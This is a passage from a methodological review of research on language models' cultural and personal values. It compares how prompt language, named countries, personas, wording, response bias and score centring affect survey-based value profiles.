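People's answers also depend on the language of the questionnaire, so a shift in a model's answers between languages is not necessarily a departure from human behaviour. Moore and colleagues assume instead that a person fluent in several languages will answer translations of a question similarly. Harzing (2005) surveyed undergraduates in 24 countries for *Does the Use of English-Language Questionnaires in Cross-National Research Obscure National Differences?* Half the students in each country answered in English and half in their native language. On most questions, including those about cultural values, the countries differed less when the students answered in English.

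A shift between languages is therefore not enough to show that a model, or a bilingual student, lacks stable values. The size and direction of the model's shift need to be compared with those of bilingual people. Moore and colleagues' human participants answered only in English, so their data don't allow this comparison. Liu and colleagues excluded countries where the survey used several languages, because the answers there might not represent the speakers of any one language.

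Existing survey data could provide a rough comparison. In Vicario and colleagues' data, 53% of respondents in Kazakhstan used Kazakh and 47% Russian, and in Ukraine 54% used Ukrainian and 46% Russian. A researcher could compare the two language groups within each country, then check whether a model's answers differ in the same way between the two languages. Because the groups also differ in ethnicity, region and upbringing, the gap between them would probably exaggerate the effect of language itself. A cleaner test would give both versions of the questionnaire to the same bilingual people, some weeks apart, and to the models.

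## Experiments that separate language from country, role and wording

If a model condemns casual sex more strongly in Arabic than in English, the language is only one possible reason. The translated question also has different wording, and Arabic suggests a different user, since most people who write in it live in Arab countries. Official translations do not remove the wording problem. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) notes that the English World Values Survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage.

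Researchers can change the implied person without changing the language by naming a country in an English prompt, and they can change only the wording by rephrasing an English item. Language is harder to isolate because translating an item also changes its wording. Researchers can come closest by using several independent translations and checking whether the difference between languages appears in all of them. The model's role also matters, since it can answer for itself, imitate someone, or predict what someone else would say.

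### Prompt language against a named country

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared how language and country affect the answers of ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and a Qwen model. They collected the answers between November 2024 and April 2025, so all ten models are now old. *Computational Linguistics* published the study in July 2026, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values*.

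The questions were 39 items from the World Values Survey and the 24 items of the Hofstede Values Survey Module, which grew out of a survey of one international company's employees. The module condenses answers into six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Native speakers corrected the translations. Each of the eleven languages represented one country, such as Hindi for India and Dutch for the Netherlands.

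The researchers asked every question in four ways: in the local language with no further instruction, in the local language with a request to reply "from the perspective of a human", and in either the local language or English with a request to reply as a person of a given nationality. Twelve runs of each prompt produced 332,640 answers.

When given the prompt with no further instruction, which most earlier studies used, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. If a model answers as an AI more often in one language than in another, its average will differ between the languages even if its view of human leisure is the same in both. The researchers therefore left these answers out of their comparisons.

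The table below gives the spread and the correlation for the other prompts. The spread is the standard deviation of a model's answers for the eleven countries, divided by their mean. The correlation compares those eleven answers with the national averages, so it is high if, for example, a model rates religion as more important for the countries where people rate it as more important.

| Prompt | Spread, WVS | Spread, Hofstede | Correlation, WVS | Correlation, Hofstede |
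|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.16 | 0.21 | .23 | .10 |
| Local language, country named | 0.20 | 0.24 | .38 | .28 |
| English, country named | 0.18 | 0.15 | .44 | .53 |

Changing the prompt language shifted the answers about as much as naming a country did, and shifted them more on the Hofstede items. But the shifts from language alone had little to do with how the countries differ. Naming the country in an English prompt produced answers that matched the national differences much better, and switching that prompt to the local language made the match worse. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that most of the variation caused by language is unrelated to human variation and can obscure the useful part.

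This ranking of the prompts held for both surveys and was similar across models, though the gains differed. Gemini's average correlation on the WVS questions rose from .04 with language alone to .43 with the country named in English, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose only from .27 to .42.

A second calculation gives more favorable results for prompt language. For each country, the researchers correlated the model's answers to 23 WVS questions with that country's averages, which tests whether the model gets the country's overall profile right. Using a country's language raised this correlation by .08 on average, compared with prompts aimed at other countries. Naming the country raised it by .16, whether the prompt was in English or the local language.

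| Country | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | .84 | .88 | .92 |
| United States | .82 | .86 | .87 |
| Germany | .76 | .80 | .85 |
| Japan | .74 | .80 | .74 |
| China | .38 | .53 | .43 |
| Brazil | .36 | .44 | .40 |
| Iran | .30 | .40 | .42 |
| Turkey | .28 | .43 | .32 |
| Egypt | .26 | .41 | .48 |
| India | .25 | .33 | .20 |
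| Russia | .23 | .39 | .46 |

The models' answers matched the top four countries well under every prompt, and no other country came close under any of them. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated .72 with those of Americans and .67 with those of Germans, but only .20 with those of Indians. The Arab perspective moved the answers furthest from the top four countries. But in English those answers were closer to Iran's averages (.67) than to Egypt's (.48), so they may reflect a general picture of a religious country rather than Egypt in particular.

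Japanese people's average answers to these questions are close to those of Germans, Americans and the Dutch, which makes Japan's place in the favoured group less surprising. Training languages don't explain the group well. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet its answers fit the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil.

Correlations don't measure the overall level of the answers or the size of the differences between countries. National averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a spread of 0.59, while the models' answers had a spread of 0.10 when only the language changed and at most 0.29 when the prompt named a country. A model can therefore put the countries in roughly the right order on this question and still give answers far more permissive than the national average for most of them.

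A caricature can also produce a good correlation if it exaggerates in the right direction. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, addressed the researchers as "Comrade" several times.

### Personalisation, role-play and prediction

Telling a model where the user comes from is a weaker instruction than telling it to imitate someone from that country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the difference matters in newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B). They asked 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic with Jordan and Spanish with Mexico.

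They used four framings, all in the language of the pair:

- *Language only*: the question alone.
- *User's country*: "I am from Jordan."
- *Persona*: "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
- *Forecast*: "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

Wedgwood and colleagues compared each answer with the model's own answer to the plain English question. The shift is the distance between the two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The directional alignment measures whether the shift went the right way:

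alignment = distance of the English answer from the human answers − distance of the new answer from the human answers.

GPT-5.4's plain English answers were on average 0.343 away from the answers of the people in question, and its forecasts were 0.270 away. The alignment is the difference, 0.073. The distance can't be zero where people disagree, because the model gives a single answer. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the closer answer is 0.4 away. The table gives the alignment, with the shift in brackets.

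| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 (0.137) | 0.007 (0.166) | 0.031 (0.193) | 0.073 (0.261) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 (0.105) | 0.018 (0.150) | 0.019 (0.192) | 0.019 (0.209) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 (0.128) | 0.038 (0.168) | 0.059 (0.216) | 0.075 (0.238) |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 (0.128) | −0.007 (0.169) | 0.020 (0.216) | 0.034 (0.255) |

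Switching only the language changed every model's answers. Gemini's moved barely closer to the population's, and the other three models' moved slightly further away. Forecasting worked best for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. It worked better than a persona in all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in only seven for Claude, whose three country framings were practically tied.

The shifts are much larger than the gains. Claude's forecasts differ from its plain English answers by 0.209 but are only 0.019 closer to people's answers, so most of the movement either left the distance to people's answers unchanged or was offset by movement away from them. Some of it may also be chance. The 21,008 responses include only one for each combination of model, framing, pair and question, so there are no repeated runs to show how much an answer varies when the prompt stays the same.

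For the three English-speaking pairs, the language-only prompt was the same plain prompt as the baseline, so including their answers would lower the average language-only shift in the table. Every prompt also ended by telling the model to pick the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure. This conflicts with the forecasting question, which asks for somebody else's view, and might have made the forecasts worse.

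The forecasts improved most for countries that differ a lot from the English-speaking ones. Jordan had the largest improvement for three models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large ones. The gains were small for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's forecasts were further from people's answers than its plain English answers were. The models' English answers are presumably already closer to people's answers in these countries, so a prompt that changes them can easily move them too far.

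Alignment improved most on religion. GPT-5.4's alignment on questions about religion and science was 0.187, more than twice its overall figure. Questions about confidence in institutions were much harder. GPT-5.4 overestimated this confidence in India and underestimated it in China. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models capture obvious differences between countries better than people's views of their courts or elections.

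None of the three smaller models built for particular languages (Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi) beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at forecasting in its own language. Jais's forecasts for Arab countries were worse than its plain answers in English.

Liu and colleagues found that prompting in a country's language usually brings models' answers closer to those of its people, but they asked for predictions, whereas the language-only prompt here elicits the model's own view. This difference may explain why the fit did not improve for three of these four models. A proper test would have the same models make predictions for a country such as Jordan in both English and Arabic, which Wedgwood and colleagues did not do.

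In the user's-country framing, the user says "I am from Jordan" but does not ask the model to change its answer. A model with a settled view could reasonably give the same answer to everyone. All four models nevertheless shifted more with this sentence than with the language alone. The shift could be tact or flattery, depending on the question, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on which behaviour is desirable.

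### New translations, new wording and another test

The most thorough controls for wording come from research on political opinions. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. The test places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Its results bear on Schwartz or WVS profiles only by analogy, because it is not a value inventory.

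With the official translations, all five models were left of centre in every language, but their order changed. Compared with English, four or five of the ten possible pairs of models swapped order in Spanish or French, depending on the axis. Some swaps mean little because the models were almost level. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.064 apart on the social axis in English.

To check whether the translations were responsible, the researchers used DeepL to retranslate the English test into Spanish and French. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. They also paraphrased the test in each language by translating it into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic position in Spanish was from its position in English. Positive numbers mean the model was further to the right in Spanish.

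| Model | Official translation | New translation | Paraphrases in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.13 | 2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

The new translations gave much the same results as the official ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues decided which shifts to trust by repeatedly drawing random sets of statements from the test and checking whether each shift kept its direction. Across both axes and all three pairs of languages, thirteen shifts passed this check with the official versions, and twelve of those also passed with the new translations. Translators' choices therefore cannot account for most of the difference between languages.

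Paraphrasing had a larger effect. It removed GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish and created a move to the left in GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5. Much of this change seems to come from the English results. Rewording the English test alone moved four of the models 0.9 to 2.5 units to the right, which makes the Spanish results look further left by comparison. Qwen-2.5 had looked perfectly stable between the two languages, but only with one English wording.

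The French results were more consistent across wordings. GPT-3.5 was more authoritarian in French than in English by 4.18 units with the official wording and 3.82 with the paraphrases, while GPT-4o was more libertarian in French by about 2.4 units with both. Some differences between languages are therefore large enough to persist when the wording changes, though GPT-3.5's large French shift did not carry over to its successors.

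Finally, the researchers replaced the Political Compass with the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. The models' answers again varied by language, but in a different pattern. In Spanish, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large now moved left on the economic axis, and GPT-3.5 no longer moved right. Only Mistral Large moved left on both tests. "This model is more left-wing in Spanish" can therefore be correct for one questionnaire and wrong for another meant to measure the same thing. Nobody has run this check on a Schwartz questionnaire, which could be done by comparing the SVS with the PVQ in two languages.

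Other political studies cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues disagree about how much language matters. Helwe and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models in 33 languages and found that a model's positions spread about two and a half times as widely across languages as across assigned nationalities. They used only machine translations, so some of that spread may come from the wording. Weeber and colleagues (2026) found almost no differences between five Western European languages on 239 policy statements. But they tested only the six of fifteen models that had passed checks for robust answers, and such models are likely to be steadier across languages too.

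Role and language also interact. When the models answered as supporters of Argentine political movements, Qwen-2.5 showed differences between Spanish and English that it had not shown without a role. Mistral Large's differences did not appear in the same places as before. Researchers therefore cannot measure the effect of language without a role and subtract it from a persona's answers.

### Conversation topics and persuasion

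Even in a single language, text that has nothing to do with values can change a value profile. Kovač and colleagues (2023) described "unexpected perspective shift effects", in which a model answers a questionnaire differently after irrelevant text or a change in the question's format. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), they gave the PVQ to models playing fictional characters or real-world personas in simulated conversations on different topics.

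They compared the results with two studies of people, one that followed 20-year-olds for eight years and one that followed 10-year-olds for two. The comparison used ipsative stability, which is high when a respondent's values keep their order of importance. In some models, a new conversation topic changed this order more than years of growing up did in people.

The comparison favours the models, because a change of topic is a much smaller change than eight years of early adulthood, and young people's values are less settled than those of a well-known character. As the researchers note, the comparison can therefore show that a model is unstable by human standards, if it is less stable than these young people, but it cannot show that a model is as stable as a human. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were playing roles. A model that cannot stay in character might still answer consistently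 when it has no character to play.

In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to change the value priorities of eight models from three families using six methods: direct instruction, rubrics, worked examples in the prompt, scenarios, persuasion and personas. The ranked values include privacy and respect, which are not among Schwartz's ten. Scenarios changed the rankings most effectively, but could also entrench them.

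Larger models were much easier to persuade than smaller ones. This fits with Moore and colleagues' finding that large models are relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations. A model that understands prompts well should change its answers when the meaning changes, but not when only the wording or language does. A small model may resist persuasion partly because it doesn't fully understand the prompt.

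### A steerable model and a model without a default

Tang and colleagues' paper, subtitled *LLM Value Rankings are Not Stable*, shows that prompts can change the rankings, but not that a model has no ranking of its own. Suppose a model rates benevolence 6 and power 2 in twenty neutral rewordings of the PVQ, then rates power 6 when told to answer as a ruthless tycoon. That model has a default profile and can depart from it on request. A second model that rated power anywhere from 2 to 6 in the same twenty rewordings would have no default profile.

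Telling the two apart requires measuring how much the answers vary when nothing relevant changes, before adding a cue. The existing results are mixed. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, an average of 87% of the repeated runs of a prompt gave the most common answer, and the figure for Llama 3.1, the least consistent model, was 76%. The pull towards the same four countries under nearly every prompt also suggests a default, because a model without one should follow the cue. But most of the models Labat and colleagues tested changed their answers so often when the options were reordered that they showed no clear default on those questions.

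A model's default can also depend on how it interprets the question. GPT-4 gave one answer about leisure for humans and the opposite answer for an AI. Averaging the two would misrepresent both, even though each might be stable.

Zhang and colleagues claim both that models converge on a "highly concentrated, idealized value core" and that no single fixed profile can describe a model's values. The two claims are compatible if the core is a model's default and the variation is its response to circumstances. But they calculated the core by averaging over the 625 invented backgrounds, and measuring a default would require answers given with no background.

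It is less clear whether changing the language counts as steering. Someone who writes in Hindi has not asked for Indian values, but the model might infer that the user is Indian and adapt, as it does to "I am from India". If such inferences caused most of the language effect, prompting in a country's language should shift answers in roughly the same direction as naming the country. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's data, naming the country moved answers towards the real national differences, while changing the language moved them just as far but mostly in unrelated directions. Most of the language effect therefore looks more like sensitivity to wording or context than an inference about the user.

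## Statistical tests of whether the answers form one structure

Researchers who ask whether a model's answers have structure are asking about correlations between its values. People who rate power unusually high tend to rate universalism unusually low, and such correlations, taken over all the values, reproduce Schwartz's circle. A model can give the same value profile every time even if its values are unrelated to each other. These correlations can't be calculated from a single completed questionnaire. That takes many respondents who differ from each other, and it isn't obvious what counts as a respondent when the subject is a language model.

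### What counts as a respondent

Researchers can choose among at least four kinds of respondent, and each choice changes what a correlation between two values describes.

| Respondents | What makes the answers differ | What a correlation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | The random draw of words | Which answers waver together |
| Personas played by one model | The person in the prompt | The model's picture of how values go together in people |
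| Different models | Training, size and developer | How models differ from each other |
| One model in several languages | Translation and language | Which answers shift together when the language changes |

The correlation between two values can change sign depending on whether it is computed across personas, runs or models. Suppose a model plays a tycoon who rates power 6 and benevolence 2, then a nurse who does the reverse. Across personas like these, the two values correlate negatively. Without a persona, the model rates benevolence 5 and power 2 in every run, so no correlation can be computed. Other models in the panel give generally higher or lower ratings, such as 6 and 3, or 4 and 1, so across models the two values correlate positively. None of these results is a mistake, but only the one from the personas resembles the human pattern.

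Schwartz's circle describes differences between people. It is not settled whether the counterpart of a person is a model, a persona or a single conversation, so it is unclear which of these correlations to compare with the human ones.

### Six models and the human circle

Rozen and colleagues treated each session, in which a model answered the whole PVQ-RR, as one respondent and tested whether 300 sessions of one model resemble 300 people. They presented the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, using models released in 2023 and 2024. After averaging the three items for each of the nineteen values, they correlated every pair of values across the 300 sessions, which gave 171 correlations. They centred the scores when comparing the order of values with the human order, but do not say whether they did so for the correlations. They then used multidimensional scaling to plot the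 values so that strongly correlated ones lie close together, and measured how far this plot differs from the human one after fitting the two.

They compared five prompts. The plain one contains only the questionnaire's instruction. Three others each add one kind of detail: a title and surname; an age, gender, occupation and hobby; or a short biography that the model wrote beforehand. The last, which they call a value anchor, tells the model to answer as a person with one stated priority, such as obeying all rules and laws. They took the wording of these priorities from a different questionnaire on the same nineteen values, so the prompt does not repeat the items the model has to answer.

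The table gives the misfit to the human picture at temperature 0.7. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Model | Plain | Name | Demographic details | Biography | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
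| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

If one scales both arrangements of points to the same size before comparing them, as is usual, the misfit ranges from 0 to 1 and averages about 0.92 between two random arrangements of nineteen points. GPT-4 with the plain prompt would then be close to chance, while every model with a value anchor would be far from it. The anchor gives every model its best or nearly its best fit. The other prompts are unreliable. For example, adding a surname brings Gemma 2 9B close to the human structure, but it helps Gemini Pro much less and the two Llama models not at all.

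The plain prompt's failure is hard to interpret. A model with perfectly fixed values would also fail this test, because scores that do not vary cannot correlate. At temperature 0, sessions deliberately differ only in whether the portraits describe men or women, so any correlations mostly reflect the change of pronouns. At 0.7, they reflect random sampling. Rozen and colleagues found that the plain prompt produced either negligible variation or different answers to questions about the same value. They conclude that one cannot treat a model as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. The inconsistent answers support this conclusion, but the lack of variation does not.

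For each value anchor, they also arranged the scores by distance around the circle from the stated value, then averaged over all the anchors. The stated value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and values on the opposite side of the circle scored lowest, roughly following a sine curve. Only Gemma 2 9B departed noticeably from this pattern. Telling a model that it obeys all rules therefore lowers its ratings of novelty and independence, though the prompt mentions neither.

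These models have evidently learned which priorities go together in people. But a model could learn this without having those priorities itself, just as a novelist can know how a rule-follower would feel about novelty without being one. The result supports using models to simulate varied respondents, one of the uses Rozen and colleagues have in mind. It is much weaker evidence about the values of a model that hasn't been told whom to imitate.

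The wording of the items may explain part of the result. *semanticfa* (2026), which introduces software for analysing questionnaires without respondents, describes a "semantic theory of survey response". In this theory, the relations among survey items come largely from what the items mean. A system that understands sentences could then reproduce much of a questionnaire's structure without having the traits the questionnaire is supposed to measure. The theory was developed for people, so some of the structure in human answers may also come from the meaning of the items.

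Putting all the items in one session can also bias the answers. Salecha and colleagues (2024), cited in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), found that models describe their own personality more flatteringly as they answer more items, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. If this drift is stronger in some sessions than in others, ratings of the most admired values will rise together for that reason alone.

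### Agreement with everything

When the respondents are different models, a preference for high or low numbers can look like a psychological trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated the two with reverse-worded items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are such a pair for neuroticism. Their model of an answer is

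x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the bias towards high or low numbers, and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-worded one.

On a five-point scale, an anxious person with θ = 4 and no bias answers 4 to the item about worrying and 2 to the one about keeping cool. A model with average anxiety (θ = 3) and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both. A questionnaire with only items like the one about worrying would give both respondents the same anxiety score.

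The same reasoning works for a whole panel. Let ρ be the correlation, across respondents, between the average answer to ordinary items and the average answer to reverse-worded ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on one kind score low on the other, and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ is positive. The share of the systematic differences that comes from bias is

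share = (1 + ρ) / 2.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models, presenting each item in a fresh chat at temperature 0. Of these models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial, including three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4. On neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 for 20,993 people and +0.68 for the models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across the five personality traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models. Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items. The correlations reported for the other 51 imply that bias accounts for about 78–87% of the differences between them.

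A second analysis covered 29 instruments: the five personality scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. For each one, Meyer and colleagues recoded the reverse-worded items and calculated the average correlation between items, which is the basis of Cronbach's alpha. In models, this average depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-worded items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). On instruments with few or no reverse-worded items, the average correlation was 0.61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally consider good to excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero.

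Bias alone would make the same models seem to have a coherent trait on a questionnaire with ordinary wording and none on a version with some items reverse-worded. Suppose four items all correlate at 0.6 only because some models tend to choose high numbers and others low ones. If all four have ordinary wording, the average correlation is 0.6. If two are reverse-worded, recoding them turns four of the six correlations into −0.6, and the average falls to −0.2.

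The 81–90% share is a proportion of the differences between models, so it can be high because the bias is large or because the models hardly differ in the trait. The commercial models were less biased than the open ones. The size of their bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice that median on openness and extraversion. Since commercial models dominate most comparisons of developers' value profiles, the 81–90% figure should not carry over to those comparisons unchanged. Meyer and colleagues also did not test any value questionnaire, and they leave open whether their results extend beyond personality and risk.

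A uniform bias also cannot produce a value order, because it adds the same amount to benevolence and to power. If a model rates benevolence far above power in a single profile, the gap has another cause. Uniform bias therefore does not explain the low rating of power that models from different developers share, but it could explain why one model scores higher on benevolence than another when the scores are uncentred.

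Earlier work found an even cruder response bias. According to Didenko and colleagues, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) gave survey questions to 43 models and found that they tended to choose the option labelled "A", even when the order of the options was randomised. After correcting for order and labels, they found that the models' answers were close to uniformly random. Didenko and colleagues also cite an experiment with a multiple-choice knowledge test that suggests the letter matters more than the position. Removing the letters cut GPT-3.5's imbalance between options from 5.5 to 1.0, while moving the letters changed little. Current commercial models answer far more systematically, though the open models that Labat and colleagues tested still changed many answers when the options were reordered.

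### Why centring is necessary and what it does

The PVQ has no reverse-worded items, since every portrait describes a person to whom the value matters. Some portraits contain a negative, such as wanting to avoid upsetting others, but "like me" still counts towards the value, so Rozen and colleagues averaged the three items for each value without recoding any. Response bias and traits are therefore hardest to tell apart on this kind of instrument. If the three benevolence items correlate strongly across a panel of models, the reason may only be that some models tend to choose high numbers.

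Values on opposite sides of the circle can partly replace the missing items, since respondents who rate one high should rate the other low. But a strong bias hides this opposition in the raw scores. Suppose that benevolence and power each have a variance of 1 across models and truly correlate at −0.5, and that the bias has a variance of 4. The bias adds its variance to the covariance of the two scores and to the variance of each, so the raw correlation is

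(−0.5 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.70.

The two opposed values now seem to support each other. If all ten values were affected this way, a factor analysis, which reduces many correlated scores to a few underlying dimensions, would produce a large first factor on which every value has a positive weight. A researcher might call this factor "moral concern", though it would measure little except a tendency to agree.

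Centring removes such a uniform bias, but it also creates correlations of its own. Take *k* unrelated scores with equal variance σ² and subtract each respondent's mean. Each centred score has a variance of σ²(1 − 1/k), and any two have a covariance of −σ²/k. Their correlation is therefore

−1 / (k − 1).

Subtracting each respondent's mean from their value scores makes otherwise unrelated scores correlate negatively. If the original scores are independent and have equal variance, the expected correlation between any two of them is −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of scores. For ten values it is −0.11 and for nineteen −0.06, which is too small to matter much. For four scores, such as one for each higher-order group, it is −0.33, so a study could report a moderate opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement even if the answers were random.

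The effect is uneven if some values vary more than others. For example, suppose nine of ten unrelated values have a variance of 1 and the tenth, power, has a variance of 11. After centring, the nine remain uncorrelated with each other, but power correlates at −0.33 with each of them. This could easily happen with language models if some answer items about power as a person might and others reply that an AI has no ambitions. Power would then vary more than the other values and appear to conflict with all of them.

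To check whether centring the scores could by itself produce the observed correlations between values, researchers can randomly reassign each value's raw ratings among the respondents, which destroys any real relation between values, then centre the scores and recompute the correlations. Only correlations that clearly differ from the shuffled ones need an explanation in terms of values. A circular plot is weak evidence for Schwartz's structure by itself, because multidimensional scaling tends to scatter equally related points over a disc or in rings. The plot supports the structure if the values appear around the circle in the order Schwartz's theory predicts.

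Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items as an easier remedy than writing new ones. On the PVQ, 6 would then mean "very much like me" for some portraits and "not like me at all" for others. They found that reversing the scale on every item does not solve the problem, and nobody has yet tested reversing it on half. This would help only if the bias is towards certain numbers or positions. A model inclined to agree with any description, whatever number stands for agreement, would still score high on every value.

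### Looking for structure without assuming the circle

Comparing models with the human circle can show that they differ from people, but not what other structure their answers might have. Two studies made fewer assumptions about that structure.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used Q-sorting, in which respondents arrange a set of statements by priority. They wrote 140 English statements to cover Schwartz's nineteen values. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted these into nine columns, with room for eight statements each in the highest and lowest columns and 28 in the middle one. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program cut each ranking into columns of the same sizes. Because the column sizes are the same for every respondent, nobody can rate everything high, and the scores don't need to be centred separately. The fixed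 sizes create a negative correlation between statements, but with 140 statements it is negligible.

The researchers derived the structure from the human data. They correlated people with each other, rather than statements with each other, and found three shared viewpoints, which they call empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Each statement's positions in the three viewpoints are its coordinates in a three-dimensional space. They located the statements for each model in a similar way, using ten repeated rankings at each of two temperatures, and compared the model's arrangement with the human one.

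The match was weak in every case that could be scored. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the highest scores at temperature 0 were 0.372 for GPT-5.1 and 0.371 for DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.065. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between all pairs of statements, never exceeded 0.18. The scores for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were undefined because each model gave the same ranking every time.

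But the human arrangement comes from differences between people's viewpoints, while the model's comes from differences between repeated runs, which are closer to uncertainty than to viewpoint. A model could rank the statements exactly as one of the human groups does and still match the human arrangement poorly if its small variations between runs followed a different pattern. The results fit this explanation, since at temperature 0 the three models with the least stable rankings (GPT-5.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3) have the three highest scores, probably because their rankings contain more variation to analyse.

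A simpler calculation by Zheng and colleagues avoids this problem. They correlated each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the best match. The median was 0.14 and the highest 0.33, whereas most of the correlations that Rozen and colleagues report for the order of the nineteen values are above 0.8. One reason for the difference is that averaging several items per value smooths out disagreement about single statements. Another may be that sorting 140 statements in one reply is laborious. An 8-billion-parameter model that returns the same ranking ten times at temperature 0.7 may be partly copying the order of the list. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with the old one at 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. This check used only three runs per prompt, but it suggests that much of what the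 method measures in GPT-5.1 depends on the prompt.

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew its list of values from text that models had written. It adapted an old idea from personality research, that people develop words for the traits they care about. The researchers used other models to identify the values expressed in the text, then removed near-duplicates. They tested 33 tuned models under 21 different prompts each, which gave 693 respondents, and again used models as judges to score each respondent's free replies on these values. Principal component analysis grouped the values into five factors.

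| Factor | Values with high weights |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity |
| Rationality | (named by the researchers as a separate factor) |

Ye and colleagues report that this system fits models' values better than Schwartz's does and predicts more accurately which of two models is safer. They tested the fit of both systems on data from the same procedure that had produced the new system, which makes its better fit less impressive.

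Four of the five factors resemble Schwartz's groups: social responsibility resembles self-transcendence, risk-taking resembles openness to change, rule-following resembles conservation, and self-competence, which includes achievement and recognition, resembles self-enhancement. This is not independent support for Schwartz's groups, because the 21 prompts were value anchors, modelled on those of Rozen and colleagues, that told the models to emphasise particular human values. The human structure was therefore already present in the variation that the analysis summarised. The judges may also have contributed, since a model that scores a reply high on equity will probably score it high on equality, whoever wrote it. Rationality, which has no obvious counterpart among Schwartz's groups, is the best candidate for a factor specific to language models. Testing this would require repeating the analysis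 on the 33 models without the anchors, although 33 respondents are few for a factor analysis of so many values.

### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two languages

A comparison of a model's profiles in English and Arabic assumes that the questionnaire works the same way in both languages. Psychologists test this assumption with an equation for each item:

answer = τ + λ × value + error.

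The loading λ is how much the answer changes with the underlying value, and the intercept τ is the expected answer when that value is zero. Measurement invariance has three levels, each including the ones before it.

- *Configural invariance*: the same items belong to the same values in both languages.
- *Metric invariance*: the loadings are equal too, so a one-point difference in the value changes the answer by the same amount. Researchers can then compare how values relate to each other or to other variables.
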